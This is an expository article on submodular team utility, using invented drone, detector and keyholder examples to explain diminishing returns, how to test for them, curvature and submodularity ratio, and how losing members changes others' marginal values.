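# Submodular team utility: redundancy, the loss of members and the behaviour of cooperating agents

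## What it means for a team's utility to be submodular

A team's utility is submodular when no agent adds more to a team than it would add to any smaller team within that team. This pattern is commonly called diminishing returns, and it occurs wherever members can duplicate each other's work, as when two cameras film the same doorway or two reviewers find the same bug. The definition depends only on the value that each possible team produces, so the agents can be robots, programs or people, and their reasons for cooperating do not matter.

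If a team's utility is submodular, losing one member never lowers what the others add, as long as they keep doing what they were doing. If extra help also never hurts, agents who pick their tasks in turn, each taking whatever adds most, reach a guaranteed fraction of the best possible result. Both statements can be false if the utility is not submodular.

The definition starts from a set function f, which assigns a number to every possible team. For a team S, f(S) is the team utility, the value that the agents in S produce together. With n agents there are 2ⁿ possible teams, counting the empty one, and each can have its own value. Bilmes (2022) emphasizes in *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* that the value of a trio need not follow from the values of its pairs. Most authors set the value of the empty team, f(∅), to zero and call such a function normalized.

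What one agent contributes is a difference between two of these values. The marginal value of agent i to a team S that does not contain it is

f(i | S) = f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S),

where S ∪ {i} is the team S with i added. So an agent has no single marginal value. It has one for each team it could join, and a statement about how much somebody contributes is incomplete until one says to which team.

### Three drones and six sites

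In an invented example, each of six sites is worth 1 if at least one drone watches it, and a second drone on the same site adds nothing. Drone A watches sites 1 to 4, drone B watches sites 3 to 5, and drone C watches sites 5 and 6. Each drone watches the same sites regardless of which other drones are flying.

| Team | Sites under watch | Team utility |
|---|---|---|
| nobody | none | 0 |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
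| B | 3, 4, 5 | 3 |
| C | 5, 6 | 2 |
| A and B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 |
| A and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4 |
| A, B and C | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 6 |

Alone, B is worth 3. It adds 2 to C, which already covers site 5, and only 1 to A, which already covers sites 3 and 4. Once A and C are both flying, B adds nothing, so f(B | {A, C}) = 6 − 6 = 0. B does the same work in all four cases, and on its own it is the second-best drone of the three. Its contribution depends on how much of that work the other drones are already doing.

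A and C share no site, so neither changes how much the other adds. A adds 4 whether it joins C or works alone. This is consistent with diminishing returns, because the definition only forbids a member's contribution from rising as the team grows.

### Two forms of one definition

The literature states the definition in two ways. The first speaks of shrinking marginal values. For every team S, every team T that contains all of S, and every agent i outside T,

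f(i | S) ≥ f(i | T).

The second compares any two teams S and T, whether or not one contains the other:

f(S) + f(T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) + f(S ∩ T).

S ∪ T is the team of everyone in either S or T, and S ∩ T is the team of those in both. Each agent appears equally often on both sides of the inequality, twice if it belongs to both S and T and once if it belongs to only one. The left side spreads the agents over two teams, while the right side puts everyone in one large team and only the shared members in the other. If the team's utility is submodular, the first arrangement is worth at least as much as the second.

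For the drone teams {A, B} and {A, C}, the left side of the inequality is 5 + 6 = 11. The right side is 6 + 4 = 10, because all three drones together are worth 6 and A, the only shared member, is worth 4. The difference of 1 comes from site 5, which B watches in one team and C watches in the other. It is counted twice on the left but only once on the right, because A does not watch it.

The inequality uses the intersection of the teams, which is easy to confuse with the intersection of their territories. Dutta, Gharesifard and Smith (2026), in *Submodular Optimization with Applications to Decision and Control*, point out that for areas in the plane the two sides are exactly equal, by the ordinary inclusion-exclusion rule. The same holds for the drones' territories, which have 5 and 6 sites, cover 6 sites between them and have 5 in common, so 5 + 6 = 6 + 5. With teams, the two sides can differ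 because the shared drones may watch fewer sites than the territories have in common. They can't watch more, since any site a shared drone watches lies in both territories, and together with the equality this proves that coverage is submodular.

Why do the two forms agree? Dutta and colleagues and Bilmes give the same short argument. Start from the second form, take a team S inside a larger team T, and apply the inequality to S ∪ {i} and T. Their union is T ∪ {i} and their intersection is S, so

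f(S ∪ {i}) + f(T) ≥ f(T ∪ {i}) + f(S),

and moving two terms across gives the first form. In the other direction, take any two teams and list the agents who are in S but not in T. Add them one at a time to S ∩ T, and in the same order to T. At each step the agent joins a smaller team in the first process than in the second, so it adds at least as much there. The first process ends at S and the second at S ∪ T. Summing the steps gives f(S) − f(S ∩ T) ≥ f(S ∪ T) − f(T), which is the second form rearranged.

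The smallest case of the inequality involves just two agents, i and j, next to some rest of the team R. Writing R+i for R with i added, call

f(R+i) + f(R+j) − f(R+i+j) − f(R)

their pair overlap: the value that i and j duplicate when the rest of the team is R. For A and B with nobody else present it is 4 + 3 − 5 − 0 = 2, which is sites 3 and 4. A team utility is submodular exactly when no pair overlap is negative, whatever the rest of the team. If one extra teammate can never raise an agent's marginal value, then a whole crowd of them, arriving one by one, cannot raise it either.

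### Additive, supermodular, monotone, subadditive

A team utility is additive, or modular, when each member's marginal value does not depend on who else is present. If f(∅) = 0, the team's value is then the sum of what its members produce alone, as with packers who each fill 40 boxes an hour at their own benches. Additive functions are submodular because they satisfy the submodular inequality with equality.

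If the inequality is reversed, the function is supermodular, and a member's marginal value never falls as the team grows, because the members complement each other. For example, if two people can carry a sofa together but neither can move it alone, each person has a value of 0 separately and the pair has a value of 1.

Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, classify the standard models of human teams as additive, submodular or supermodular. Models in which the team's output is the sum of its members' outputs are additive. Contests, in which people work separately and only the best result counts, are submodular, and so are models in which a team does better the more distinct perspectives its members bring. Models that reward interaction between pairs of members are supermodular. Which assumption fits a team therefore depends on how its members work.

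A real team's utility need not be submodular, supermodular or additive. Bilmes gives an example of such a function, using what a person would pay for breakfast items. Coffee and tea are substitutes, while milk makes coffee worth more. Lemon and milk don't affect each other's value until there is tea, when they compete because nobody wants both in one cup. Two programmers and a tester could easily form a similar team, if the programmers duplicate each other's work and the tester is useless until one of them has written something. Submodularity must hold for every agent and every pair of nested teams, so one pair of agents who complement each other in one context is enough to break it.

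A team utility is monotone if adding a member never lowers it. Coverage is monotone, but submodular functions in general need not be. Suppose each drone costs 1.5 to fly, and subtract that cost from the team utility. Every marginal value drops by the same 1.5, so returns diminish exactly as before. A and C together are now worth 6 − 3 = 3, and adding B lowers the team utility to 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. Dutta and colleagues give a more extreme example, which translates roughly to a team of ordinary agents worth 1 each, plus one agent that is slightly better than any of them alone but fixes the whole team's output at its own level whenever it is present. This function is submodular, and the larger the team, the more utility is lost when that agent joins. A function that is normalized, monotone and submodular is often called a polymatroid function.

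People most often mistake subadditivity, a weaker property, for submodularity. A function is subadditive if f(S ∪ T) ≤ f(S) + f(T), so the whole is never worth more than the sum of its parts. Every non-negative submodular function is subadditive, because dropping the term f(S ∩ T) from the second form above gives this inequality. But a subadditive function need not be submodular. Suppose there are two jobs worth 1 each, one of which needs a single agent and the other two agents working together. One agent produces 1, two agents still produce 1 because they can finish either job but not both, and three agents produce 2. This function is subadditive but not submodular, because the third agent adds 1 after the second added 0.

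The value in that example depends only on the number of agents. Krause and Golovin state that such a function is submodular exactly when it is concave in the size of the team, meaning that each added agent raises the value by no more than the previous one did. The sequence 0, 1, 1, 2 fails because the third agent adds more than the second. In practice, the easiest comparison is between a whole team's output and the total of what its members do alone. A team output below that total is consistent with diminishing returns but does not establish them, since the three agents in this sequence produce 2 together and would total 3 alone.

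### Four common forms

Weighted coverage generalizes the drones. There is a list of items u (sites, bugs, customers), each with a weight wᵤ ≥ 0, and the team collects the weight of every item that at least one member covers:

f(S) = Σᵤ wᵤ · cᵤ(S), where cᵤ(S) is 1 if some member of S covers u and 0 otherwise.

An agent's marginal value to a team S is the total weight of the items that the agent covers and no member of S covers. Adding members to S can only shrink this set of items or leave it unchanged.

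Often coverage is a matter of chance. If detector i notices an event with probability pᵢ, and the detectors fail independently of each other, the probability that at least one of them notices is

f(S) = 1 − Πᵢ (1 − pᵢ), with the product running over the members of S.

The marginal value of another detector is its own pᵢ times the probability that all the others miss. If each detector catches half of all events, one catches 50 percent, two catch 75 percent and three catch 87.5 percent, so the third adds 12.5 percentage points, compared with 50 for the first. Bilmes calls the weighted sum of these detection probabilities over many features probabilistic coverage, and ordinary coverage is the special case in which every pᵢ is 0 or 1. Dutta and colleagues describe robot search in the same way, with a team's chance of finding a hidden target depending on which searcher goes where.

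In the contest model of Kleinberg and Raghu, each member makes a separate attempt of random quality Xᵢ and only the best one counts:

f(S) = E[max Xᵢ], the expected value of the highest quality among the members of S.

If the result of every attempt is fixed, a newcomer adds the amount by which its attempt beats the team's best so far, or nothing if it doesn't. More teammates can only raise that best or leave it unchanged, so they never increase what the newcomer adds. This holds for every possible set of results, and therefore on average, which makes this utility submodular. For example, suppose one agent always scores 6, while another scores 10 half the time and 0 otherwise. Alone they are worth 6 and 5. Together they are worth 8, so the erratic agent's marginal value drops from 5 to 2. A second copy of the steady agent would add nothing to the first.

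The argument does not require the attempts to be independent. It does assume that teammates do not affect the quality of a member's attempt, so it does not cover agents who inspire or distract each other. The detectors fit the same pattern, with quality 1 for a detection and 0 for a miss. Their product formula requires independent failures, but returns diminish even when failures are correlated. If the same fog blinds all three detectors at once, the second and third add less than the formula predicts.

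When the members are sensors, the natural measure of value is information. With Xₛ for the readings of all sensors in S and H for Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits, one can set

f(S) = H(Xₛ).

The marginal value of a sensor is the uncertainty that remains about its reading once the others are known. On average, learning more readings cannot increase this uncertainty. Suppose two sensors each report a yes or a no with equal probability. The first adds 1 bit. The second adds about 0.47 bits if it agrees with the first nine times in ten, and none if it always agrees. Dutta and colleagues explain that this measure suits sensor placement because the total entropy of all candidate locations is fixed, so choosing the sensors with the highest joint entropy also leaves the least uncertainty about the locations without one. Information about a separate quantity, such as the position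 of a target that the sensors observe with errors, is a different function and is submodular only under further conditions on those errors.

### When agents choose what to do

The drones so far had fixed posts, so the team's value depended only on who was on it. Usually agents can choose between actions, and the value also depends on which ones they take. The standard approach is to define f on sets of agent-action pairs rather than sets of agents. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Submodular Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Effective Online Distributed Task Allocation*. Their ground set, the collection from which sets are drawn, contains a pair (i, a) for every agent i and every action a available to it. Their motivating case is a group of mobile robots whose fields of view overlap, so the area they cover together is less than the sum of the areas they cover individually.

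Suppose drone B can either keep watching sites 3 to 5 or move to watch sites 5 and 6. With no other drones watching, staying is worth 3 and moving is worth 2. With A watching sites 1 to 4, staying adds 1 and moving adds 2, so B should move. Seeing this requires a separate marginal value for each of B's options.

Some sets of pairs now contain both of B's options, which a single drone cannot carry out. The function f still gives such a set a value (4, for sites 3 to 6, as if there were two copies of B), and the submodular inequality must hold for these sets too. To keep them out of the plan, a separate rule makes a set feasible only if it contains at most one pair for each agent. This rule is called a partition constraint because it divides the ground set into one block per agent and limits what a plan may take from each block. Three agents with ten actions each have 30 pairs and over a billion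 sets of pairs, but only 11³ = 1,331 of these sets are feasible, since each agent can take one of its ten actions or do nothing. The number of feasible sets still multiplies by 11 with each new agent.

Feasible sets of this kind form a partition matroid. A matroid is a family of permitted sets with two main properties. Any subset of a permitted set is also permitted, and if one permitted set is larger than another, some element of the larger set can be added to the smaller one to form another permitted set. When each agent takes at most one action, the second property holds because a plan with more pairs must include an agent who is idle in the smaller plan, and that agent's action can be added to the smaller plan. This classification matters because the guarantees for agents who choose in turn depend on the kind of constraint they face.

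The blocks also describe who decides what. In *Optimal Algorithms for Submodular Maximization with Distributed Constraints* (2019), each agent chooses only from its own block and learns the others' choices only through direct communication. *Near-Optimal Online Learning for Multi-Agent Submodular Coordination* (2025) studies a harder setting, in which agents act over repeated rounds without knowing the coming utility functions or the others' choices, and each perceives only its own surroundings. Membership is a special case in which every agent has one action and the only question is whether it takes part.

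### Where the idea came from

The mathematics grew out of matroid theory, which began in the 1930s as an abstract account of linear independence. The rank of a set of vectors, meaning the number of independent directions among them, is submodular because a new vector adds 1 if it points in a new direction and 0 if it doesn't, and a redundant vector stays redundant as the set grows. Jack Edmonds developed the general theory around 1970. At about the same time, the game theorist Lloyd Shapley studied the opposite case in *Cores of convex games* (1971). In convex games the incentive to join a coalition grows with the coalition, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cooperative Games* derives this from the two-set inequality with its sign reversed. "Convex" in that literature therefore means supermodular, which can confuse people who read across fields. Submodularity became a practical tool after George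 Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that picking elements one at a time by marginal value comes within a constant factor of the best set of a given size.

Submodularity reached multi-agent work largely through sensing. Engineers who had to place sensors noticed that coverage and information gain were submodular, and the idea carried over to robots with cameras because they are mobile sensors. Dutta and colleagues trace its use through 2009 work on searchers hunting a moving target to later work on coverage by mixed robot teams, task allocation and path planning under attack. Liu and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and reward. Each of their agents draws one action from its own probability distribution, which automatically satisfies the partition constraint, and is trained on its marginal value to the rest of the team.

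## Testing whether a team has diminishing returns

The best evidence that a team's utility is submodular is a proof based on how the members' work combines, which covers every possible team without trial runs. If nobody can describe the work precisely enough for a proof, the designer has to run different teams and compare their results. One clearly negative pair overlap is enough to show that the property fails, but measurements rarely show that it holds, because the number of overlaps grows exponentially with the number of agents.

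### Building a proof from known pieces

A proof usually starts from a known submodular form, such as coverage or the best of several attempts. Bilmes describes another versatile submodular form, in which each agent brings a fixed, non-negative amount of some resource and the team's value is a concave function of the total. Agents who deliver different loads of firewood to one cabin fit this form if each extra log is worth a little less than the one before.

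Several operations turn submodular functions into new ones:

- Adding submodular functions together, with any non-negative weights. The pair overlap of a sum is the sum of the pair overlaps, so non-negative pieces can't produce a negative total. An average over random conditions is a sum of this kind. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, point out that one can therefore choose temperature sensors for their average usefulness over different times of day.
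- Adding or subtracting an additive function, such as the members' wages. This leaves every pair overlap unchanged.
- Capping a monotone function. If a client pays the drones for at most five sites, the payment is still submodular.
- Replacing items by bundles. If each agent brings a bundle of items, and the team's value is a monotone submodular function of the pooled items, it is also a submodular function of the set of agents.
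- Fixing part of the team. If some agents always take part and others never do, the value is submodular in the remaining ones.

*Submodular and strongly submodular functions and diversities* (2026) lists the rules for sums, caps and bundles. In *Submodularity Is Barely Testable*, Palit and Yoshida (2026) prove the rules for additive terms and partly fixed teams.

Unlike a cap, a minimum requirement can break diminishing returns even when coverage is submodular. If the client pays 1 for five or more sites and nothing for fewer, drones A and B each earn 0 alone but 1 together.

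A choice between plans can also break submodularity. Suppose a team must commit to one of two jobs, where one yields a utility of 1 however many agents take part and the other yields 0.6 per agent. Each job's utility is submodular. But the better job yields 1 for one agent, 1.2 for two and 1.8 for three, so the third agent adds 0.6 after the second added only 0.2. A proof for agents with fixed actions therefore doesn't automatically apply to a team that re-plans.

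### Observers of a hidden state

Many teams exist to find something out, such as where a target is or whether a program has a bug. Let Y be the hidden state and Xₛ the observations of the agents in S. A natural team utility is the mutual information between them, meaning the expected reduction in uncertainty about Y:

f(S) = H(Y) − H(Y | Xₛ).

Krause and Guestrin prove that this function is monotone and submodular if the agents' observations are independent given the hidden state Y. This means that once Y is known, the readings of any group of agents carry no further information about those of the others. Sensors that measure the same temperature with unrelated errors satisfy this condition.

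The mutual information between the team's readings Xₛ and Y is submodular if the readings are independent given Y. It equals H(Xₛ) − H(Xₛ | Y). The first term is the joint entropy of the readings, which is always submodular. Under the independence condition, the second term is the sum of H(Xᵢ | Y) over the members, so it is additive, and subtracting an additive function keeps submodularity.

Without the condition, the result can fail. In Krause and Guestrin's counterexample, X and Y are independent fair coin flips and the hidden state Z is their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Either coin alone provides no information about Z, but both together determine it. Their pair overlap is therefore 0 + 0 − 1 − 0 = −1 bit. A more realistic example is a microphone that picks up only traffic, which helps in working out what a speaker said only if a second microphone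 recorded both the speaker and the same traffic.

Checking that agents are independent in pairs does not establish that a team has diminishing returns. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) claims submodularity for a team of code checkers on the assumption that any two of them are independent given whether the code has a bug. In an invented counterexample, two checkers report separate coin flips, and a third reports whether the flips differ, reversing its answer if there is a bug. Any two of these reports look like independent coin flips whether or not there is a bug, so no pair provides any information about it. All three together reveal with certainty whether there is a bug.

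Rajan measured correlations of 0.05 to 0.25 between the checkers' scores, but these figures pool all the samples and don't settle the matter either. A closer check would be to compute the correlations separately for buggy and correct code, and look for patterns among three or more checkers.

The theorem is about information, but a team can waste some of its information when it makes a decision. Suppose voters choose between two equally likely answers, each voter is independently right 60 percent of the time, the majority wins, and a coin toss settles ties. The team is right 50 percent of the time with no voters, 60 percent with one, 60 percent with two and 64.8 percent with three. The second voter adds nothing and the third adds 4.8 percentage points, so the team's accuracy is not submodular even though the information in the votes is.

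### Checking pairs of agents

When no proof is available, a designer can test whether the utility is submodular by measuring the pair overlaps. It is submodular exactly when none of them is negative. Measuring the overlap between agents i and j, given a set R of other agents, requires the values of four teams: R alone, R with i, R with j, and R with both.

With n agents there are n(n−1)/2 pairs, and each pair can stand beside 2ⁿ⁻² different rests of the team.

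| Agents | Possible teams | Pair overlaps |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 11,520 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 49,807,360 |

The team of three drones passes the test. The overlap is 2 for A and B, 1 for B and C, and 0 for A and C, whether or not the third drone is present.

If agents choose between actions, n is the number of agent-action pairs, which can be much larger than the number of agents. Some overlaps are then between two actions of the same agent. A designer can measure these overlaps by running two copies of the agent if it is a program, but has to get them from a simulation or a model if it is a physical robot.

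Checking every overlap is usually impractical with more than about ten agents, so the designer has to sample. *Is submodularity testable?* (Seshadhri and Vondrák, 2010) analyzes the simplest method, which repeatedly picks a random team and two agents outside it and computes their overlap, stopping at the first negative overlap or after a set number of tries. If 1 percent of all overlaps are negative, 300 exact checks have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

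A random sample of checks can find no violations even when there are serious ones. Suppose two of 20 agents hold the two keys needed to open one lock. They are one pair in 190, so it takes about 570 random checks to have a 95 percent chance of testing them together. Now suppose the job is to carry a sofa, which any two of the 20 can do but nobody can do alone. The overlap is negative only when nobody else is present, which happens in one check in 262,144, because a random team drawn from the other 18 nearly always has several members already. It's better to sample separately at each team size, with extra checks at the sizes the designer expects to use and on pairs of agents who seem likely to need each other.

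A cleverer method could not improve much on this for very large teams. Seshadhri and Vondrák constructed functions that have a single negative overlap but require changes to about 2^(n/2) values before they become submodular. In November 2026 Palit and Yoshida settled the main question that the earlier paper had left open, proving that every method that reliably tells submodular functions from functions far from submodular needs at least 2^(√n/5) evaluations. Here "far" means that at least some small fixed share of the values would have to change to make the function submodular.

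This bound does not make testing impractical for a team of ordinary size. The formula gives 4 evaluations for 100 agents and reaches a million only at about 10,000 agents. The functions in the proof also violate submodularity by only 2⁻ⁿ, which is too little to matter to a designer. Blais and Bommireddi (2016), in *Testing submodularity and other properties of valuation functions*, measure distance by the size of the errors instead of the share of wrong values. They show that, for utilities between 0 and 1, the number of evaluations then depends on the tolerance but not on the number of agents. All of these results assume exact values, but noise is the bigger problem for most real teams.

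### How many runs a measurement takes

Suppose f is a team's success rate, and the designer estimates it from m independent runs of each team. Near 50 percent success, each estimate has a variance of 0.25/m. A pair overlap combines four of these estimates, so its variance is 1/m and its standard error is 1/√m. An overlap of 0.05 (five percentage points) reaches two standard errors when 2/√m = 0.05, so m = 1,600 runs per team. Estimating one overlap therefore takes 6,400 runs, and estimating f for all 1,024 teams that can be formed from ten agents takes about 1.6 million.

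Even with that many runs, half of all experiments will produce an estimate less than two standard errors from zero if the true overlap is −0.05. With 3,600 runs per team, about 84 percent will produce an estimate more than two standard errors from zero.

Testing many overlaps at once also produces false alarms. In an additive team every true overlap is zero, but about 260 of 11,520 estimates would fall more than two standard errors below zero by chance. To keep the risk of any false alarm under 5 percent, the designer would need a threshold of roughly 4.5 standard errors. An overlap of −0.05 would reach that threshold only with about 8,000 runs per team.

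The easiest way to reduce the number of runs needed is to give all four teams the same tasks, because differences in difficulty between tasks then largely cancel out. If the outcomes of each pair of teams have a correlation of 0.5 across tasks, half as many runs are needed. Fewer runs are also needed when success rates are far from 50 percent. At 90 percent, an overlap of 0.05 equals two standard errors with fewer than 600 runs per team.

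Rajan's experiment with code checkers is small and settles little. The team consists of four static-analysis programs, which examine code without running it and look for correctness, security, performance and style problems. Rajan tested all 15 combinations on 29 code samples. Average accuracy rose from 32.8 percent for one checker to 47.7 for two, 61.2 for three and 72.4 for all four. The gains shrank from 14.9 to 13.5 to 11.2 points, which Rajan takes as confirmation of diminishing returns.

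The averages are misleading because larger teams more often include the correctness checker, which is far better than the others. It belongs to a quarter of the single-checker teams, half of the pairs and three quarters of the trios. Among the teams that include it, average accuracy falls slightly with size, from 75.9 percent for the checker alone to 74.7 percent for pairs, 73.6 percent for trios and 72.4 percent for the full team of four.

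The pair overlaps are more informative. The one missing value is the accuracy of an empty team, which would approve everything and be right on the 5 correct samples out of 29. Of the 24 overlaps, 16 are zero, 4 are positive and 4 are negative. All 4 negative overlaps involve the performance checker, which adds nothing alone but adds one correct verdict when it joins the correctness or the security checker. Accuracy on these samples is therefore not strictly submodular. But each violation rests on a single sample, which is far too little to show that the same would happen on other code.

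### Complements and obstruction

Knowing where negative overlaps usually come from helps when so few runs are available. The most obvious source is a task that needs several contributions at once. If opening a lock is worth 1 and two agents each hold one of its two keys, each agent is worth 0 alone and the pair is worth 1, so their overlap is −1.

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), a paper on valuing training examples, describes a more general version. In ordinary coverage, a team gets the full value of a group of interchangeable items once it has one of them. The paper changes the rule so that the team needs r of them. With r = 2, the first item adds nothing, the second adds the group's whole value and the third adds nothing. Returns rise and then fall, so the function is neither submodular nor supermodular. Returns follow the same pattern for a team of reviewers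 when approval requires two of them.

When agents get in each other's way, adding one can lower the team's utility, but the utility can still be submodular. Suppose each robot in a corridor can move 4 loads an hour, and every pair of robots loses 2 loads an hour waiting for each other. One robot moves 4 loads an hour, two move 6, three move 6 and four move 4. The fourth robot lowers the total, so the utility isn't monotone. The marginal values are 4, 2, 0 and −2. They never rise, so the utility is submodular. In a measured example of interference, adding Rajan's security checker to the correctness checker lowers the number of correct verdicts from 22 to 20, while the overlap between the two is positive.

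Obstruction breaks submodularity if the first offender does all the damage. If any one noisy neighbour can ruin a recording worth 3, the first to make noise has a marginal value of −3 and the second has a marginal value of 0, so their overlap is 0 + 0 − 0 − 3 = −3. When agents are interchangeable, as these neighbours are, submodularity requires each additional agent to do at least as much damage as the previous one.

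### Curvature and the submodularity ratio

A yes or no test doesn't measure how much members duplicate each other, which can differ greatly between two submodular teams. It also doesn't distinguish a team that fails by very little from one that fails by a lot.

Curvature measures the duplication. For a monotone submodular utility with f(∅) = 0, it compares what each agent adds to all the others with what it produces alone:

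κ = 1 − minᵢ f(i | everyone else) / f(i | ∅),

leaving out agents who are worth nothing even alone. If κ = 0, the team is additive. If κ = 1, at least one member is worth something alone but nothing once all the others are present.

Among the three drones, A is worth 4 alone and adds 2 to B and C, a ratio of 0.5. C is worth 2 alone and adds 1 to A and B, also a ratio of 0.5. B is worth 3 alone and adds 0 to A and C. The smallest ratio is 0, so the curvature is 1. Without B, the curvature is 0, because A and C share no sites. One redundant member can therefore determine the curvature of the whole team, so a designer should also look at the individual ratios. For ten agents, these require only 21 measurements, one for each agent alone, one for each team with one member missing and one for the full team.

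For teams that aren't quite submodular, Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, introduced the submodularity ratio. They wanted to explain why choosing variables for a regression one at a time works well even when the variables are strongly correlated and the quality of the fit is not submodular. Their ratio compares what newcomers add separately with what they add together. For an existing team L and a group of newcomers S, it is

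Σ f(i | L) / (f(L ∪ S) − f(L)), with the sum running over the newcomers i in S.

The submodularity ratio γ is the smallest value of this fraction over all choices of L and S, usually with a limit on their size. Without a limit, a monotone utility is submodular exactly when γ = 1. If two agents each solve 40 percent of tasks alone and 90 percent together, then γ = 0.8/0.9 ≈ 0.89, so their utility is close to submodular. For the two keyholders, γ = 0, the lowest possible value.

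Bian, Buhmann and colleagues (2017), in *Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications*, extend curvature to monotone functions that aren't submodular and combine the two measures. If a designer fills a team of fixed size by repeatedly adding the agent with the largest marginal value, the result is worth at least

(1/κ)(1 − e^(−κγ))

of the best possible team of that size. As κ approaches 0, this fraction approaches γ. The table applies the formula to the examples so far, plus a team of two programmers and a tester. There, either programmer's code is worth 2, a second programmer adds nothing, and the tester adds 1 if there is code to test.

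| Team | Smallest overlap | Curvature κ | Ratio γ | Guaranteed fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drones A, B and C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Drones A and C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two programmers and a tester | −1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Two agents, 40% each and 90% together | −0.1 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Two keyholders | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The keyholders have a curvature of 0 although their values are far from additive. In the extended definition, κ = 0 means only that no agent's marginal value ever falls, so low curvature is reassuring only if γ is also high. Low curvature means that agents duplicate little of each other's value, and high γ means that judging candidates one at a time won't miss much value that only a combination can produce.

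The submodularity ratio γ has two practical weaknesses. It is a minimum over an enormous number of cases, so a sample can only give an upper bound. It also doesn't reflect how much of the team's output is affected. In the keyholder example, γ is 0 even if the lock protects only 1 percent of a large team's output.

*When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* uses the submodularity defect, a measure that doesn't have this second problem. The defect is the largest amount by which any agent's marginal value rises as a team grows. For that lock it is only 1 percent of the output. If the defect is ε and k members are added one at a time, the guaranteed utility is lower than it would be for a submodular utility by at most an amount proportional to kε.

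The defect can also be much smaller once some members are already in place. In one of the paper's examples, a program learns the cutoff between two classes of numbers, and the first example from the second class adds far more accuracy if the program already has examples from the first. The defect is 0.25 in accuracy, but it is at most 4/m on average once the program has m random examples. Similarly, if one programmer is always on the team, the other adds 0 and the tester adds 1 in either order, so the utility of the remaining choices is additive. A designer who knows which members will always be present can restrict the pairwise test to teams that include them, which leaves fewer overlaps to measure and may remove the negative ones.

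## Working out what the loss of a member does to the others

When a member leaves a team with a submodular utility and the others keep the same actions, each remaining member's marginal value rises by exactly its pair overlap with the member who left. If the others choose new actions, the departure can make a remaining member less valuable, even though the utility is submodular.

### The effect of one departure

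Take two agents i and j, and call the rest of the team R. While j is present, i adds f(R+i+j) − f(R+j). After j leaves, i adds f(R+i) − f(R). Subtracting the first from the second gives the change in i's marginal value:

f(i | R) − f(i | R+j) = f(R+i) + f(R+j) − f(R+i+j) − f(R).

When j leaves, i's marginal value changes by the pair overlap of i and j, which is never negative under submodularity, so i's marginal value cannot fall. The overlap is the same if i and j are swapped, so j's marginal value would rise by the same amount if i left instead.

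For the three drones, the effects of each departure are as follows.

| Team | A adds | B adds | C adds | Team utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| A has left | – | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B has left | 4 | – | 2 | 6 |
| C has left | 2 | 1 | – | 5 |

If A leaves, B's marginal value rises from 0 to 2, because B is now the only drone watching sites 3 and 4. C shares no site with A, so its marginal value stays at 1. If B leaves, A's marginal value rises from 2 to 4 and C's from 1 to 2. Losing either A or B raises the other's marginal value by 2, although A watches more sites.

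The team does not gain when A leaves and B's marginal value rises. The team utility falls from 6 to 4, and B watches the same three sites as before. B's marginal value rises only because losing B as well would now leave two more sites unwatched. If B leaves instead, the marginal values of A and C rise from a total of 3 to 6, but the team utility stays at 6. Whether an agent in B's position would also start to behave differently is a separate question.

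Auction theorists use the same quantity. *Substitute Valuations* (Hajek, 2007) applies it to goods that one buyer acquires together, and *Substitute Goods and Multi-Item Auctions* (Milgrom, 2011) applies it to competing bidders. Economists call goods or bidders "substitutes" when they duplicate each other's value.

The overlap between two agents can change when a third leaves. In the earlier example of three detectors that each catch half of all events, each adds 12.5 percentage points to the other two. After one fails, the remaining two add 25 points each, and after another fails, the last adds 50. The first failure therefore raises a survivor's marginal value by 12.5 points, and the second by 25. A designer who measured the overlaps in the full team has to measure them again after a loss.

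These increases are limited, because an agent's marginal value cannot exceed what it produces alone, however many teammates leave. Curvature (κ) gives a tighter limit when it is below 1. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* proves that an agent's leave-one-out value, the drop in team utility when only that agent is removed, is at least 1 − κ times its marginal value to any smaller team. If the curvature is 0.5, departures can at most double what a surviving agent adds.

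### Losing two members or more

If j leaves first, the team loses j's leave-one-out value. If i then leaves too, the team loses i's marginal value, which is now higher by the overlap. So the total loss is

f(R+i+j) − f(R) = f(i | R+j) + f(j | R+i) + the pair overlap of i and j.

Losing only drone B doesn't lower the team's utility, and losing only drone A lowers it by 2, but losing both lowers it by 0 + 2 + 2 = 4. The extra 2 comes from sites 3 and 4, which stay under watch as long as either drone remains. Losing B and C lowers utility by 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A and C watch no sites in common, so losing both lowers it by 2 + 1 = 3.

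Computing the loss for every possible pair of departures takes far fewer measurements than a full test of submodularity. With ten agents, it requires the values of 56 of the 1,024 possible teams: the full team, the ten with one member missing and the 45 with two missing.

We can calculate the loss of a larger group by removing its members one at a time and adding up the drops in team utility. Under submodularity, each drop is at least that member's leave-one-out value in the full team, so the total loss is at least the sum of those values. If the curvature κ is below 1, the loss is also at most that sum divided by 1 − κ. With a curvature of 0.5, for example, the loss is between one and two times the sum.

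Bikhchandani and Mishra (2026), in *Strategy-proof and Efficient Job Matching with Participation Constraints*, prove that a utility is submodular exactly when the lower bound holds for every team and every group within it, meaning that losing the group reduces utility by at least the sum of the single losses. Checking only departures from the full team, the weaker condition that Maniyar (2026) uses for bidders in *Fair Combinatorial Auctions*, is not enough. Suppose any one agent produces 1, any two produce 2.5 and all three produce 3. Starting from the full team, losing one agent reduces output by 0.5, losing two reduces it by 2 and losing all three reduces it by 3, so the loss of two or more agents always exceeds the sum of the single losses. But the utility is not submodular, because the second agent adds 1.5 after the first added only 1.

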